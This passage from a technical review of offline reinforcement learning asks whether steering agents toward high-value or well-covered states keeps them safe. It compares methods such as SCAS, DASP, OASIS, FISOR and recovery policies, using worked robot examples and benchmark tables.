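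Mao and colleagues also added the SCAS term to three existing methods. On nine of the walking-robot logs, it raised the total score from 678.4 to 755.5 for CQL, from 692.4 to 730.3 for IQL, and from 677.4 to 693.2 for TD3+BC, which mixes ordinary RL with imitation. SCAS on its own scored higher, at 764.9. They suspect the combinations are too conservative, because the SCAS term and the existing methods both discourage unfamiliar actions.

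### Tests of where the agent goes

Three other experiments test recovery more closely. In one, Mao and colleagues removed a quarter of a simple maze from the log, then started the agent at random places inside the missing quarter. SCAS took an average of 22.8 steps to leave it, compared with 37.7 for IQL and between 51 and 85 for the other four methods. SCAS also scored highest by far, with 571.9 against 335.0 for IQL. It generalized impressively given how little noise it trained with. But the comparison left out SDC and OSR, so the result supports state correction in general and not specifically the preference for high value.

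In the second experiment, Mao and colleagues disturbed the policy's actions with noise during the test, for up to 40 steps per episode, on three Hopper logs and one Walker2d log. SCAS scored higher than SDC, CQL and TD3+BC at each level of disturbance and lost less of its performance. The comparison includes plain state correction, in the form of SDC, but SDC differs from SCAS in more than its choice of destination.

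The third experiment comes closest to showing where SCAS steers the agent. Mao and colleagues trained policies on a HalfCheetah dataset that mixes medium and expert behavior, ran each policy for 50,000 steps, and plotted the states it visited alongside a sample from the dataset. They colored each state by its value according to a separate agent trained online to convergence, so the colors don't depend on SCAS's own estimates. CQL and TD3+BC often entered states outside the dataset, where values were extremely low. SCAS stayed almost entirely within the dataset and rarely visited one region there that also had low values.

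This behavior is desirable, since a policy that followed the log's mixture of states would keep visiting the low-value region. We can't tell from the plot what caused it, because the Q term also steers the policy away from low value. The plot also doesn't include SDC, and it reduces many dimensions to two with t-SNE, which preserves neighborhoods better than distances or densities.

### When a density score does better

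DASP's correction term uses density and ignores value, yet in two sets of tests DASP scores at least as well as SCAS, which prefers high-value states. Jiang and colleagues report that DASP averages 89.0 over 15 logs of walking robots, compared with 76.3 for SCAS. On AntMaze the two are nearly tied, at 68.6 and 68.5.

The breakdown by log makes this result more surprising. On the three logs that contain only expert behavior, the methods are within a point of each other. DASP's lead comes from the other logs, which contain mediocre, mixed or random behavior. A preference for better-covered states should help most on these logs.

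However, DASP's policy also maximizes Q, so the comparison is between two complete algorithms. The DASP team varied the weight of the density term on logs from a partly trained policy, and the results suggest that the rest of the algorithm accounts for much of the lead.

| Log | SCAS | DASP, weight 0.01 | DASP, best weight | DASP, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 46.6 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 51.6 |
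| Hopper medium | 102.5 | 104.8 | 108.6 | 100.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 82.3 | 101.6 | 108.6 | 85.6 |

With the density term weighted at 0.01, a fifth to a tenth of the best setting, DASP beats SCAS by 19 points on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Raising the weight to its best value adds another 4 to 7 points. Jiang and colleagues don't report a run without the density term, so even the small weight might contribute to the lead, but it seems more likely that most of the gap doesn't depend on density.

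The two methods were also tuned differently. Jiang and colleagues chose the density weight for each walking robot, while the SCAS scores in their table come from a single fixed setting. Mao and colleagues also report a lightly tuned version of SCAS, which uses the better of two values of λ for each log. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs, this raises the SCAS average from 85.0 to 89.6, closing a little under a third of the gap to DASP's 101.0. On AntMaze, where the two methods had tied, it raises the SCAS average from 68.5 to 73.4, almost 5 points above DASP.

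Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. SDC scores 94.8 on the Hopper medium-replay log in Mao and colleagues' table but 48.2 in the DASP paper's. On the matching Walker2d log, it scores 78.5 and 30.3, respectively. A version of OSR with ten Q-networks averages 86.2 in the DASP paper, well above SCAS, even though its correction term does not distinguish between good and bad covered states. How an algorithm learns its Q-values seems to affect these averages at least as much as how it chooses where to return.

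The comparison therefore shows that a method can score well on the benchmark without a value-aware correction term, at least when the Q-values are good and episodes end soon after a fall. It doesn't show that density is a better guide than value.

These scores again measure return, not the number of falls. A fairer test would add both correction terms to the same Q-learning algorithm, then measure reward and count falls after a push. The DASP paper did not include SCAS in its push tests or in its tests on mixtures of expert and random data.

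## Is a high-value state a safe state?

In the corridor example, value weighting kept the robot off the floor because a fall ended its rewards and the edge gave no more reward than the corridor. Both conditions depend on that particular reward function, and a small change to it reverses the result.

### When danger pays

Let the edge now pay 6 per step instead of 1, perhaps because the robot picks up parcels there. Half of all visits to the edge still end in a fall. Its value becomes

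V(edge) = 6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 10.5

The corridor is still worth 10, so the edge now has the highest value of the three places. The table shows SCAS's target, which multiplies each place's share of the log by exp(αV). As before, the falls column includes the half of the robots at the edge that fall one step later.

| α | Corridor | Edge | Floor | Falls | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
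| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 65% | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 29.7% | 0.9% | 16% | 10.06 |
| 1 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0.01% | 18% | 10.18 |
| 5 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% | 40% | 10.40 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 49% | 10.49 |

A little value weighting still helps a great deal, because it gets the robot off the floor. From α = 1 upward, each increase in α raises both the average value and the number of falls. This happens even though the values are correct and the weighting does what its designers intended. When the robot falls, it loses only the reward it would have earned afterward, and six points at the edge more than make up for that.

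These figures assume that a robot in the corridor stays there. If it can step back to the edge, the highest-value policy is to do so every time, which raises the corridor's value to 10.76. A robot that follows this policy eventually falls with probability one.

Published reward functions have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a trip in which a car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher score. Only one of the nine was for a racing game, where scoring the crash higher might be excusable. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

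Even a reward that includes a collision penalty may not reflect how severe a collision is. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one common approach uses a single penalty set by hand, so a low-speed bump gets the same penalty as hitting pedestrians at high speed. The review found no standard that defines safety in a way designers could build into a reward.

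A penalty for each step can also make failure the best option. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Reaching either state ends the episode. Unless the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2, the best policy is to enter it, because that stops the step penalties sooner.

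### Reward and danger in the same records

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) argue in *OASIS* that high reward and danger often occur together in real logs, as they do in the parcel example. They call a log "tempting" if the policies that generated it earn more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. Such policies must break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does.

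The experiments covered six simulated tasks and trained several methods on tempting logs, which were built with few safe trajectories. BCQ-Lag is an offline method that uses the cost labels and penalizes cost more heavily when the policy's estimated cost exceeds the limit. OASIS uses a generative model to produce new low-cost, high-reward data from the log, then trains BCQ-Lag on that data. Costs are reported as multiples of the limit, so anything above 1 is unsafe.

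| Task | Imitation: reward | Imitation: cost | BCQ-Lag: reward | BCQ-Lag: cost | OASIS: reward | OASIS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55 | 2.04 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.94 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.62 | 3.48 | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.73 | 2.53 | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.59 | 3.39 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
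| DroneCircle | 0.82 | 3.29 | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on every task, even though it had the cost labels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the part of its training that keeps the policy close to the log, most of which is unsafe. With the generated data, the same learner stayed within the limit on all six tasks but earned less reward on each. The loss in reward ranged from 0.03 on CarCircle to 0.63 on DroneRun, so how strongly reward conflicts with safety depends on the task.

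Yao and colleagues deliberately made these logs tempting, but the conflict between reward and safety also exists in fuller logs. Liu and colleagues imitated only the low-cost trajectories in their benchmark, which brought the average cost below the limit. The average reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34 on one group of tasks, 0.64 to 0.52 on another, and 0.42 to 0.18 on the driving tasks. Some of the drop may come from having less data to imitate.

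Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing what a stronger preference for reward does. Their planner generates short trajectories that should respect a cost limit, then nudges them in whatever direction raises the predicted reward. On the driving tasks, with the cost limit exerting its weakest influence, they varied the strength of the nudge:

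| Strength | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 0.08 | 0.51 | 1.84 |

The last doubling of the nudge toward high reward added 0.02 to the reward but more than doubled the cost, taking the planner over the limit. Chen and colleagues explain that in many logs the features that predict high reward also predict high cost, so nudging the planner toward one also moves it toward the other. When they made the cost limit's influence eight times stronger, the cost never rose above 0.21, but the strongest nudge then lowered the reward.

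### Averages and rare disasters

Value is an average over everything that might happen, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Imagine two routes through a warehouse. The first always returns 10. The second returns 12 on 99 trips out of 100, but on the other trip the robot falls down a shaft, for a return of −100. The second route has the higher value:

0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−100) = 10.88

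A limit on failure probability requires P(failure) ≤ δ for some small δ. With δ = 0.001, the limit rules out the second route, however high its reward.

A tail measure averages only the worst outcomes. The usual one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction q of outcomes. With q = 0.05, the worst five trips in a hundred on the second route are the fall and four ordinary trips:

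CVaR = (−100 + 4 × 12) / 5 = −10.4

The first route has a CVaR of 10, which is much better than the second's. But both measures can still accept a route on which the robot occasionally falls. If it fell only once in 10,000 trips, the second route would have a CVaR of 11.8 and also meet the limit on failure probability. Someone still has to choose δ or q to suit how bad the failure is.

Researchers often limit cost only on average too. The standard problem in safe RL is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit κ. If κ is 10, a policy can meet the limit with a cost of 10 in every episode, or with a cost of zero in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth. *OSIL* (2026) reports the CVaR of cost alongside the mean. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) contrasts the limit on expected cost with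 a condition on each state, h(s) ≤ 0, where h is positive wherever the agent violates a constraint. The objective in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets the limit on expected cost to zero. Because costs are never negative, they can average zero only if violations have probability zero.

Knox and colleagues worked out how many successes a reward function accepts in exchange for one disaster. They look for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

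G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. Rearranging gives the number of successes that make up for one crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

If staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −10, then ten successful trips offset one crash. For a car that makes 10-kilometer trips and should drive a million kilometers between crashes, a crash would have to score about −100,000. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would score driving no worse than staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

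Designers may have a reason to keep crash penalties mild. Early in trial-and-error training, a car that crashes constantly and is heavily penalized each time may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good enough policy instead, and such a policy is available to an offline learner whose log contains competent driving.

### Dangers that the log barely records

The values so far have been exact, but SCAS estimates V using a Q-network trained on the same log. Where bad outcomes are rare, the network has few examples of them to learn from.

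Suppose an action makes the robot fall 1 percent of the time, and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000. The risk should lower the action's value by 10. But if the log contains 100 uses of the action, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them ended in a fall, and the estimated risk is then zero. Across 20 such places, about seven will look harmless, and value weighting will steer the robot toward those seven. Pessimism about unlogged actions doesn't help, because each of these actions was logged 100 times. A bigger penalty doesn't help either, because it is multiplied by an estimated risk of zero.

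Liu and colleagues see the effects of such errors in methods that estimate future cost with a Q-function. They note that small errors in Q rarely matter much in ordinary offline RL. With a safety limit, however, underestimating cost makes a policy unsafe, and overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. CPQ produced both kinds of policy. It incurred 12.5 times the allowed cost on a task where a simulated car has to press buttons. On the driving tasks, it averaged only 6 percent of the allowed cost but earned almost no reward. Most methods became safer when the researchers gave them more of the data, as expected if rare dangers were the problem, though more data improves other estimates too.

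Chen and colleagues also compared learned predictions of total cost with the true totals, and on several tasks the correlation was low and unstable. Their predictor had to estimate cost from trajectories with added noise, which is harder than estimating it from a clean state. Still, when they used such a predictor to steer the planner away from cost, the planner exceeded the limit on all five tasks they tried, while their normal version stayed within it on all five.

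### Skill or luck?

Exact values would not solve everything, because SCAS weights each logged step by the state that actually came next. Go back to the original rewards, with the edge worth 5.5. At α = 0.5, the weight exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) is

edge to corridor: e^2.25 = 9.5

corridor to corridor: e⁰ = 1

edge to floor: e^−2.75 = 0.06

An escape from the edge therefore gets about 150 times as much weight as a fall. If the robots that escaped had grabbed a rail and the others had not, this weighting works well, and the policy learns to grab the rail. If all of them did the same thing and chance determined which ones fell, the weights are exactly the same, but the policy learns to act as if it will escape by luck.

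As with the leap for the platform, this does harm when a safer action is available. Imagine that the robot at the edge can either lunge for the corridor, which works half the time, or hold still for a step and remain at the edge. Holding still has a weight of 1. The lunge has an average weight of

0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 4.8

The lunge takes the robot to states worth 5 on average, while holding still keeps it at the edge, which is worth 5.5, so the lunge is the worse choice. Yet if the log contains both actions equally often, the policy that best fits the target lunges 83 percent of the time. This happens because the exponential raises the weight of a large gain far more than it lowers the weight of an equally large loss. Averaging the outcomes before taking the exponential would give the lunge a weight of exp(0.5 × (5 − 5.5)) = 0.78, correctly below that of holding still.

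Mao and colleagues prove an exact match in their Proposition 1, but the result requires deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't apply here. At the original edge, the outcome of every action is a coin toss, so no policy can reach the corridor more than half the time, yet the target gives the corridor a probability of 99 percent. Proposition 2 covers random dynamics, but it guarantees only that the policy keeps to logged actions, which include the lunge.

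SCAS is exposed to luck in only one step at a time, because V(s′) already averages over later outcomes. Decision Transformer learns to predict the action that went with a desired total reward, so it is exposed to luck across the whole episode. Paster and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with CQL and their own remedy, ESPER, on three tasks with random outcomes, each with a best possible average score of 1.

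| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER sorts the logged trajectories into groups, and trains the grouping so that a trajectory's group does not help predict what the environment did by chance. It then replaces each trajectory's reward with the average for its group. This is the same fix as averaging the outcomes of a lunge before weighting them. CQL also averages over outcomes but scores low on Connect Four, so removing luck is not enough to play well.

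### How much can a failure penalty fix?

A defender of value could reply that the parcel example is just a badly designed reward. If the robot pays a one-off penalty of p when it lands on the floor, the edge is worth

V(edge) = 6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × p) = 10.5 − 0.45p

which is below 10 as soon as p exceeds about 1.11. The corridor is then the best place again.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for deterministic systems, there is a finite penalty for failure above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible and still earns as much as any safe policy could. Larger penalties do no harm in theory. The proof requires a limit on how long an agent can delay failure once it has become unavoidable, because discounting shrinks distant penalties.

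A variant from Thomas and colleagues shows how quickly the required penalty grows. In their setup, a failed agent pays C at every step from then on, and failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. The unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step until then, while a safe one earns at least r_min forever. The safe action is therefore better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Safe states are guaranteed to have higher optimal values than states where failure is inevitable only if the penalty C, applied at every step after failure, is large enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, C has to exceed 1.9 if failure comes within 10 steps and 193 if it can take 50.

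The penalty needed for failure also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward of 1 for being near its target position at any speed, it could collect reward on the way to an unavoidable failure, and preventing this everywhere required a penalty of 111. When it earned reward only for reaching its equilibrium, any penalty above zero was enough.

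In random environments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of failure as small as possible. They derive a sufficient penalty from two properties of the task. D is the longest an episode can be expected to last, and C is the task's controllability, a measure of how much the choice of policy changes the chance of avoiding failure. The reward for failing must be below

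(R_min − R_max) · D/C

For rewards between −0.1 and 1, D = 20 and C = 0.05, the penalty is −440. Nobody knows D and C in advance for a realistic task, so the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty as it learns and makes it harsher after accidents. An offline learner can't adjust the penalty this way because it has no new accidents to learn from. The paper also reports that too large a penalty slows learning.

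Chen and colleagues set a penalty using only the log. They subtract it from the predicted reward of every trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, and they make it large enough that the best of these trajectories scores below the worst of the others. In the parcel example, where rewards run from 0 to 6, the penalty is more than 60 over a long horizon, when 1.11 would have been enough. This rule is crude but safe to apply, as long as the log has cost labels and contains the failures in question.

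In the parcel example, no penalty reliably makes an optimal robot accept a 1 percent risk and no more. The robot always goes to the edge if the penalty is below 1.11, never goes if it is above, and has no preference at exactly 1.11. Massiani and colleagues show that this is a general problem whenever the permitted risk is above zero. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values.

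SCAS needs a larger penalty than an optimal policy does, because its target favors better states without excluding worse ones. When the edge and the corridor are both worth 10, the robot still goes to the edge in a quarter of cases, whatever the value of α, because the edge accounts for a quarter of the logged visits to the two. At α = 0.5, reducing the edge's share to below 1 percent requires a penalty of about 17.

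A penalty can even make the luck problem worse. Suppose the robot that can lunge or hold still keeps its original rewards but gets a penalty of 10 for a fall. If the robot usually lunges, the edge is now worth 1 instead of 5.5, so a successful escape looks like a much bigger gain. The average weight of a lunge rises from 4.8 to 45, or to 25 with SCAS's cap, while the weight of holding still stays at 1. The separate Q term favors holding still, which it correctly rates at 1.9, over the lunge, which it rates at 1. Whether the weights or the Q term has more influence depends on λ, the setting that balances them, and not on how dangerous the fall is.

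## How can an agent be steered to safety instead of familiarity?

A failure penalty combines danger and reward into one number, so enough reward can always offset some danger. An agent can instead estimate danger separately. In the corridor example, a state's risk is the lowest probability of ending up on the floor that any policy can achieve from that state. This risk is 0 from the corridor, 0.5 from the edge and 1 from the floor. Parcels at the edge raised the edge's value from 5.5 to 10.5 but did not change its risk. A thousand more records of the floor would not change the floor's risk either.

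The difficulty is estimating such a number from a log. Researchers have tried several ways, which need different labels and fail in different places.

### A second value function for cost

Cost-constrained offline RL needs a cost label on every logged step. It learns a second value function,

V_c(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

and looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays within a limit κ. The usual approach combines the two with a multiplier λ:

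maximize over π, minimize over λ ≥ 0: E[total reward] − λ · (E[total cost] − κ)

Like the multiplier in SDC, λ rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls when it doesn't, so the designer has to choose only a limit, not the size of the penalty. But an offline learner can't run its policy to check whether it stays within that limit, so λ responds to an estimate. If the estimate is too low, λ falls and the protection is lost.

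Liu and colleagues tested this family of methods on their 38 tasks, training each method for three cost limits with three random seeds. The table shows average cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Method | Navigation and speed-limit tasks | Run and circle tasks | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 |
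| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Imitation of low-cost trajectories | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the multiplier, and COptiDICE reweights the logged steps to resemble those of a good policy within the limit. All three far exceed the limit nearly everywhere. BEAR-Lag meets it on the driving tasks but earns almost no reward there. CDT and the imitators, which don't rely on a learned cost value, do much better, and CDT earns more reward than the imitators in every group. These results are probably better than someone with only a log could get, since Liu and colleagues tuned each method by running its policies in the simulator.

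Poor cost estimates are one cause. Another is the log itself, as Yao and colleagues show with a bound on how far a learned policy's cost can be from that of the best safe policy:

|cost difference| ≤ 2C_max/(1 − γ) · (D_states + D_actions)

C_max is the largest cost of one step. D_states measures how much the log's states differ from those the best safe policy would visit, and D_actions measures how differently the learned policy and the best safe policy act. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If C_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, even a D_states of 0.01 allows the discounted cost to differ by 2. A method that keeps the learned policy close to an unsafe log also keeps D_actions large.

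Their method, OASIS, therefore changes the data.

1. Train a diffusion model on short stretches of the log, each labeled with its reward and cost.
2. Starting from logged states, generate new stretches with a low cost and a high reward as the target.
3. Fill in the actions with an inverse dynamics model, and the rewards and costs with learned models.
4. Train BCQ-Lag on the generated data.

This data brought BCQ-Lag within the limit on the six tempting logs. Yao and colleagues had first tried giving safe, rewarding records more weight, which worked when the log covered every combination of reward and cost but not when safe, rewarding records were scarce. On one task, a generated dataset less than 2 percent the size of the original was enough to train a good policy. Step 3 is the weak point because learned models supply the labels. If the generator produces a movement that no real robot could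 make, the cost model may still label it safe. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations are still hard to achieve with imperfect data.

### Learning from deaths

Hospital records don't label how unsafe each step was, but they do include whether each patient died or recovered. Fatemi and colleagues use only these outcomes to learn which states are dead ends. They train two Q-networks without discounting. The reward for Q_D is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the reward for Q_R is 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. If the networks were exact, −Q_D(s, a) would be the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, and Q_R(s, a) would be the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a dead end, Q_D would then be −1 for every treatment.

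They also derive a rule for treatments:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death with a probability of at least 80 percent, a policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. This rule effectively excludes near-certain disasters but is lenient about smaller risks. In the corridor example, it forbids stepping onto the floor but allows the robot to step to the edge half the time. The robot would then fall in a quarter of cases, even though it could have gone to the corridor instead.

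With real patients, the networks' estimates are far from exact. Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the median estimate across 25 possible treatments fell below −0.25 for death and 0.75 for recovery. These cutoffs are far from the values for a true dead end, which are −1 and 0. The researchers chose them to keep both false alarms and missed deaths low.

Even a low false alarm rate can mislead when deaths are rare. Up to 48 hours before the end of their records, the method flagged 2.7 percent of the patients who died as being in a dead end, and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of survivors. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If both rates apply to the whole set, the method raised about eight correct alarms and five false ones. Giving up on those five patients would have been a terrible mistake, and the paper warns against using the flags to withhold treatment.

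The flags may be more useful as early warnings. Fatemi and colleagues aligned the records of 74 patients who died and 77 who survived at each patient's first flag, whether red or yellow (a looser threshold). The two groups had similar estimates before the flag, but afterward the survivors' estimates improved and the others' fell sharply. The estimates began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments patients received then scored well below the five best of the 25 treatment options. This suggests that some patients could still have been saved, but the scores come from the same networks that produced the flags, and no clinicians reviewed the higher-scoring alternatives.

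*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces each single estimate with a distribution of possible values, so that a flag can respond to the bad end of the range. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on avoiding dead ends, say this identifies them earlier.

### The largest region an agent can keep safe

Where a sensor can measure how close an agent is to violating a constraint, a log contains more information than deaths or crashes. Let h(s) be positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, present a method called FISOR, which estimates

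V_h(s) = min over policies π of (max over times t of h(s_t))

V_h(s) is the worst constraint value along the best available path from state s, a quantity used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. If V_h(s) ≤ 0, some policy starting from s can satisfy the constraint forever. The states where this holds form the largest feasible region, which in a deterministic environment is the viability kernel.

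For the car that needs 25 meters to stop, h is its position relative to the wall, so h = −40 means it is 40 meters before the wall. From there, the best policy brakes and stops 15 meters short, so V_h = −15. From 10 meters before the wall, the car would need 15 meters beyond the wall to stop, so V_h = 15.

V_h is also easier to use than a cost value when estimates contain errors. Costs are never negative, so a perfectly safe state has a cost value of zero, and even a small overestimate makes it look unsafe. A comfortably safe state has a V_h well below zero, which leaves room for error. When Zheng and colleagues replaced V_h with a cost value on eight tasks, reward fell on all of them, and cost exceeded the limit on two.

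FISOR learns V_h by passing the worst violation backward through the log:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

The discount factor is close to 1, so the first term is small. V_h(s) should be the lowest Q_h of any action, but a search over all actions would pick unlogged ones whose estimates happen to be too low. FISOR instead fits V_h to the logged actions using a squared error weighted by 0.9 for actions with a Q_h below V_h and 0.1 for those above. This pulls V_h toward the Q_h of the safest logged action.

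Familiarity still affects the safety estimate, because V_h depends on how often the safe action appears in the log. Suppose a state has a safe action with Q_h = −1 and a dangerous one with Q_h = 1. If the log contains both equally often, V_h is −0.8 and the state counts as feasible. If only one record in 20 contains the safe action, V_h is 0.36 and the state counts as infeasible, even though a safe action is in the log.

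Random outcomes cause a different error. Let h be −1 while the robot is upright and 1 when it is on the floor. At the edge, where half of all moves end in a fall, the update averages the two outcomes, so Q_h is about 0 and the edge just barely counts as feasible. If h were 10 on the floor, Q_h would be 4.5 and the edge would count as infeasible. In a random environment, whether a state counts as feasible therefore depends on the scale of h, much as the effect of a penalty depends on its size.

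The policy imitates logged actions with weights that change at the border of the feasible region:

- In a feasible state, an action has the weight exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and otherwise zero.
- In an infeasible state, it has the weight exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)).

A_r is the advantage in reward and A_h is the corresponding advantage in h, so a lower A_h means a smaller violation. The policy pursues reward only in states where the agent can stay safe. In all other states, it tries to limit the violation, which amounts to state correction aimed at safety.

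On six tasks with a simulated car, the average cost was 0.53 times the limit with the second rule and 4.1 times the limit without it. The policy without the rule had no training in infeasible states, so the comparison shows that agents need to learn recovery, but not that this kind of recovery works better than returning to dense states.

Across 26 tasks, FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit every time, with the same settings throughout. It still fell short of its goal of zero violations. On one pushing task it incurred about nine units of cost per episode, or 0.89 times the limit of 10. On two tasks where a car has to press buttons, it was safe but earned almost no reward. Yao and colleagues also ran FISOR on their tempting logs, where it stayed within the limit on five of six tasks but reached 2.52 times the limit with a simulated drone. They attribute the excess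 to a shortage of low-cost, high-reward trajectories, and Zheng and colleagues warn that small datasets could hurt their method.

Several follow-up papers address these gaps. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adds pessimism about unfamiliar actions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) is designed for logs with few violations, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the safe region depend on a cost budget.

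### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

FISOR trains one policy for both jobs. Zhang and colleagues split them. A task policy pursues reward, a recovery policy does nothing but avoid failure, and a safety critic Q_c decides which one acts:

use the task policy's action a if Q_c(s, a) < ε; otherwise use the recovery policy's action

An episode ends at its first failure, which has a cost of 1. Without discounting, Q_c is the probability of failure after action a if the recovery policy chooses every later action.

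The last clause separates this method from its predecessor, Recovery RL, whose critic estimates risk as if the task policy will stay in control. At the logged state s in the corridor example, a robot that keeps acting as the log did will fall 65 percent of the time, so Recovery RL's critic would rate s as dangerous. With a recovery policy that always goes to the corridor, the risk at s is zero. The newer critic measures whether any policy could still avoid failure, which is the definition of a safe state.

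In a deterministic environment, a threshold on the cost value can separate safe states from dead ends. With discounting, safe states have a cost value of 0 under the best recovery policy, while dead ends have a value of at least γ^(H−1) if failure always follows within H steps of entering one. For γ = 0.95 and H = 20, that minimum is about 0.38, so the threshold can be set between 0 and 0.38. Random environments have no such gap, and Zhang and colleagues choose a small ε as the threshold.

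The critic needs many examples of failure to learn from. Zhang and colleagues built a log of two million steps, half from the training history of an ordinary RL agent and half from random actions, and kept only the 100 steps before each violation. This log would be a poor target for a method that returns to dense states, but it is well suited to learning where danger begins.

They then added the recovery system to a policy that had learned its task entirely offline with IQL and had mostly ignored safety. The table shows the average reward and violation rate over 500 test episodes.

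| Robot | IQL alone | With Recovery RL | With the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.7 (76%) | 3.7 (6%) | 9.9 (4%) |
| Car | 11.4 (94%) | 0.1 (9%) | 10.8 (12%) |
| Four-legged robot | 18.9 (84%) | 0.7 (0%) | 9.4 (0%) |

Both systems prevent most violations, but Recovery RL does so by intervening so often that the robots get little done. With the new critic, the recovery policy controlled about 30 percent of steps on the first two robots and 85 percent on the third.

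Zhang and colleagues let the recovery policy try unlogged actions, because an unknown action is better than one that certainly leads to failure. When they restricted the policy to logged actions, it became unsafe in states where the log contained no safe ones. FISOR has the same restriction, since its weights only rescale how often the behavior policy took each action. The drawback of allowing unlogged actions is that the log provides no evidence that they work.

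Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, apply the idea to a robot arm that has to bring its gripper or an object to a different goal each time, with an obstacle in the way. Their recovery policy aims for the goal as well as for low cost, so it is meant to go around the obstacle and carry on. (The paper prints its objective as a minimization, which would reverse both aims.)

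The recovery policy learns only from trajectories that incurred some cost but still reached the goal. These show how to get out of unsafe states, but they leave out the failures. If luck decided which arms escaped, the policy would learn to rely on luck, as it would from any log filtered by outcome. Cao and colleagues also set the cost of the last unsafe step in each violation to zero, which encourages actions that end the violation.

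They tested 14 combinations of task and log, with a cost limit of 1.5 per episode. Their method reached the goal in 73 percent of trials at an average cost of 1.22. WGCSL, the basis for their goal-seeking policy, reached it in 65 percent at a cost of 4.28. Avoiding the obstacle also helped with the task, because a collision often stops the arm from finishing. But the method exceeded the limit in five combinations, with costs between 1.75 and 2.52. In all five, random behavior made up 80 or 90 percent of the log, so the recovery policy had fewer examples of correct behavior to learn from.

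### When the safety estimate is wrong

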